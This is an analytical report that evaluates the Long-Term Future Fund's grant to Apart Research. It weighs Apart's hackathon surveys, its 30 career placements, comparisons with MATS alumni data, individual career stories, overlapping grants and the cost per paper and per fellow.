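By November 2025, Apart had counted 30 people who took roles at other organisations after its programmes. The LTFF provided roughly a quarter of Apart's known funding in the period around its grant, so crediting it in proportion to its funding would give it about six people. The number who changed career because of the grant is probably smaller, perhaps one to three, but nobody has measured it.

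### What participants told Apart

In a mid-2023 funding request, Apart Research reported that its hackathons had raised participants' own estimates of their chance of an AI safety career by 9.15%. Its December 2023 application clarifies that this meant percentage points, so someone who estimated a 20% chance beforehand would have estimated about 29% afterwards.

Participants also said they were likely to recommend the events, with an average of 8.7 out of 10 in the first document and 8.6 in the second. Eighty percent said the weekend was at least twice as valuable to them as what they would otherwise have done.

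The career figure probably comes from an early survey, because it didn't change between the two documents even though Apart ran six more hackathons in that time. It may come from data that a commenter, apparently from Apart, offered to share privately under *Analysis of AI Safety Surveys for Field Building Insights*. The data covered participants' attitudes before and after the first two Alignment Jams.

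Apart did not report how many people responded. At the Bogotá hub in 2026, 16 of the 33 people who came on the first day answered Apart's survey afterwards. If the response rate was similar in 2023, the results leave out about half of the participants, probably the less enthusiastic half.

The survey also had no comparison group, such as people who signed up but couldn't come, and Apart reported no follow-up to check whether the enthusiasm lasted. People who have just finished a hard weekend with a new team may be unusually optimistic about doing similar work for a living.

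Taken literally, a rise of 9.15 percentage points among the 1,248 participants Apart had counted by December 2023 would mean about 114 extra careers in AI safety. Nearly two years later, after several thousand more people had taken part, Apart knew of 30. It certainly missed some, and other participants may still enter the field. But the gap is large enough that the survey is poor evidence of how many people changed career.

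### Thirty placements

Apart Research reported 26 placements at more than 20 organisations in May 2025 and 30 placements that November. Thirty placements is equal to 29% of Apart's 105 fellows, or 0.6% of its 5,000 participants.

The first percentage is accurate only if every placement went to a fellow, which Apart doesn't say. It also includes recent fellows who had hardly had time to find a job, and people who never wanted one. The second percentage is even less reliable because Apart counts participants loosely.

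It is also unclear what counts as a placement. In 2025 Kran listed employers including METR, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Four placements were at Martian, a company building a team to study the inside of AI models. The list also included AI for Animals and HiddenLayer, a security company. Kran didn't say what most of these people do, and a job at Google DeepMind may have nothing to do with safety. Kran listed places on other training programmes separately, so the 30 placements are probably mostly jobs.

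The count is probably too low as well. In 2023, Yashvardhan Sharma, an Apart donor, suggested that it track participants' careers over time. Kran replied that Apart hadn't had the capacity to do this for everyone. More than two years later, Apart said it had collected little data on people at its local sites and was working to improve this. Organisers in Paris and at Georgia Tech had told it of several career changes that it hadn't included in the count.

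### What other alumni data show

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including 52 from Apart, about half of all its fellows. Nine of the 52 (17%) did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 7% of people from MATS and 11% overall.

Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni in the dataset were working in AI safety, but didn't give a separate figure for Apart. If Apart matched the average, about 42 of its 52 alumni would be in the field, but Apart has counted only 30 placements. Either Apart's alumni are less likely than average to work in AI safety, or Apart's count leaves out many who do. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and calls the estimate directional. People who have left the field may also be less likely to list an AI safety fellowship on LinkedIn.

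MATS has published much more about its alumni. In 2024, it surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

Even if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, about 36% of all MATS alumni would have been working in it. This falls to about 23% without independent researchers, whom Apart's placement count presumably also leaves out. Apart's 29% is a similar minimum, so its record looks respectable next to that of MATS, a full-time programme that paid participants $4,800 a month in the summer of 2023. However, MATS alumni had less time to find jobs before the survey, and Apart's 29% may include people who were never fellows.

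The larger difference is that MATS asked its alumni whether their publications would have happened anyway and whether the programme had done any harm. On the first question, 78% of respondents said "possibly" or "probably" not. On the second, one person thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and another said that MATS had slowed their involvement in the field.

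MATS later followed up with people who had stayed on for an extension and reported that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, while 17% had not found employment. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 18 people. MATS also acknowledged that it had found no clear case of someone who planned to join a leading AI company and did so. Apart's appeals to donors include no comparably unflattering information about its own fellows.

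These are still self-reports, and MATS describes the results of its 2025 survey of 123 alumni as an upper bound, because successful alumni are more likely to respond. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Apart's fellows can get the first two by finishing a paper. Apart probably offers less of the other two, because its fellows spend less time with senior researchers who could recommend them.

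### Four careers

Sami Jawhar is Apart's best-documented success. According to Apart Research, he was a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics who took part in the March 2024 hackathon with METR, then joined METR's technical staff largely because of it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) confirms the job by listing him as a METR author. The paper measures AI systems by how long humans take to do the tasks that the AI completes half the time.

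METR was partly looking for staff, so it deserves some of the credit. Someone with Jawhar's experience might well have found another way in. The LTFF's claim to credit is weaker still, because its grant probably came too late to pay for the event. The grant more plausibly helped with what Jawhar did next at Apart. DarkBench lists him as a joint first author, already employed by METR.

Philip Quirke went from an IT career with no AI experience to jobs at FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research, and Martian. FAR.AI's profile, *Philip Quirke*, confirms both employers and says he was a research project manager at FAR.AI. He had previously been a software architect and had managed teams of up to 30 people, so he already had much of what a project manager needs.

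The other two stories come only from Apart. Cameron Tice founded Geodesic Research, which works on the safety of AI systems' written reasoning, and told Apart that applying to one of its hackathons had changed his life. Luke Marks became a research fellow at Anthropic and estimated that Apart's fellowship had saved him one and a half to two years.

Marks estimated the size of the effect, which makes this testimonial more useful than most. If the estimate is right, Apart should get credit for up to two extra years of safety research, not for a whole career that would have started anyway.

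Renan Araujo, who is outside Apart, gave a smaller example in a comment on Apart's 2023 request, writing that the Condor Camp hackathon had drawn one former camp participant back into AI governance. That person led a team and later used its project to get into another fellowship. Most of the careers Apart has influenced may be more like this person's than like Jawhar's.

### One career, several grants

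The LTFF also supported Quirke directly. Zhang and colleagues list a $61,000 grant to him in February 2024, a month before Apart's, for six months of study to speed up his move into AI safety. He was to produce a paper and tools for understanding complex abilities in machine-learning models.

Apart counts Quirke among its successes and includes the $90,000 he raised in grants. The LTFF's $61,000 is probably part of that total. If so, most of the $90,000 that Apart presents as a result of its programme was another payment towards the same career change, from one of Apart's own funders. Apart also lists £60,000 that one of its teams won from the UK's AI Security Institute. Winning a grant shows that someone outside Apart thought the work was promising, but a donor adding up costs would need to count these grants as costs rather than benefits.

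The LTFF can't count Quirke's career in full toward both grants. Apart may have made him a strong enough applicant to get the $61,000, and the $61,000 may have given him the time to become employable. Apart's help and the $61,000 could each have been necessary without being sufficient. But any help Apart gave him in winning that grant came before Apart received the LTFF's money.

Chris Mathwin took part in an Apart interpretability hackathon and told Apart that he had learned significantly more than he would have by spending the time elsewhere. He also went through MATS, which the LTFF had funded. In January 2024, the fund gave him $28,325 for six months of independent research after MATS. The LTFF therefore funded both Mathwin and two organisations that trained him. Apart doesn't claim to have got him into MATS, and the weekend hackathon was presumably the smallest part of his training.

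This overlap also makes Apart look cheaper than it is. Apart doesn't usually pay its fellows, so they need a job, savings or another grant to live on. Quirke's six months of study cost about twelve times what Apart says it spends on a fellow.

### What a paper or a fellow costs

In May 2025, Apart Research told donors that $100,000 would produce four peer-reviewed papers, or $25,000 each, and that $5,000 would support one fellow. A few months earlier, it had put a fellow's direct cost at about $3,000.

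The prices look low compared with Apart's whole budget. Apart planned to spend $954,800 the following year and promised 10 to 15 papers, or $64,000 to $95,000 per paper. That range is too high, because the budget also paid for hackathons and for training people whose papers failed. But the papers couldn't exist without most of those costs, so $25,000 per paper is too low.

Apart's past spending per fellow and per paper is a better check. Between December 2023 and May 2025, it added 81 fellows and 19 peer-reviewed papers. In roughly that period it raised about $1.01 million, made up of the $680,000 it reported for the year before its campaign and the earlier grants from the LTFF and ACX. It must have spent nearly all of this, because by May 2025 it was about to run out of money. That is about $12,500 per fellow, or $53,000 per paper if all the spending is attributed to the papers.

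The table applies each figure to the LTFF's $272,800. The rows are different ways of counting the same money, so they shouldn't be added together.

| Basis | Cost of one | What $272,800 would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Apart's price for a paper | $25,000 | 11 papers |
| Apart's past spending, per paper | $53,000 | 5 papers |
| Apart's 2025 plan, per paper | $64,000–$95,000 | 3–4 papers |
| Apart's price for a fellow | $5,000 | 55 fellows |
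| Apart's past spending, per fellow | $12,500 | 22 fellows |

Apart's own prices can't accurately measure what the grant achieved. They imply that the grant funded 55 fellows, which would be two-thirds of all the fellows Apart added in the period, from about a quarter of the money. All of these costs also leave out free computing power from Apart's partners, which Apart later valued at more than $5,000 per fellow.

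Hackathons are much cheaper. In November 2025, Apart Research said that $12,500 would pay for one with more than 300 people, or about $42 each. The Bogotá hub cost about $3,430, or $104 for each of the 33 people who came and about $310 per report. Nearly half of the money went to food. The LTFF's grant would have paid for nearly 80 hubs at the same cost.

But $104 is only the cost of adding a site to an event Apart was already running. It excludes the organiser's unpaid work and the judging, prizes and website that Apart provided centrally. A volunteer in Bogotá can run a hackathon for the price of the catering only if someone else pays for those central services, and the LTFF's grant was for this kind of cost.

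### What would have happened without the LTFF

The LTFF provided about 27% of the $1.01 million. Its share of Apart's 2024 income alone was probably higher. The LTFF gave 44% of the roughly $626,000 in known grants from that year, with the rest coming from ACX and SFF, but any other income would lower that share.

Kran also wrote that Apart's budget hadn't grown by more than half from the previous year. If that refers to the $954,800 plan, the 2024 budget was at least roughly $637,000, and the LTFF's grant was at most roughly 43% of it.

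A proportional share of the results for the whole period is about five papers and 22 fellows. For careers, the share is about six placements, since Apart had 26 by May 2025 and only a few of them can date from before 2024. In December 2023, Apart could point to just two fellows on track for research positions, both at Oxford.

The difference the grant made may not match its proportional share, though, because another funder might have replaced the money. ACX's $59,000 would have funded Apart for only about two months at its existing size, but SFF's general support that year was slightly larger than the LTFF's and could have paid the same salaries. If SFF's money arrived soon enough, Apart would probably have survived 2024 without the LTFF, with fewer staff and a smaller fellowship.

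Events in 2025 suggest that other funders wouldn't have replaced all the money. After the LTFF turned Apart down, Apart ended up with about half its planned staff, and Kran's account doesn't suggest that any other funder was eager to take over the LTFF's part. But Apart's plans were much more expensive by then, so a gap in 2024 would have been easier to fill.

The grant therefore probably had its clearest effect on how fast the fellowship grew in 2024. Its effect on careers is harder to estimate because it also depends on how many people would have entered the field without Apart. If a quarter to a half of those Apart placed would not have entered the field otherwise, which is a guess, the LTFF's share falls from six careers to between 1.5 and 3. Allowing for money that other funders would have provided reduces it slightly more.
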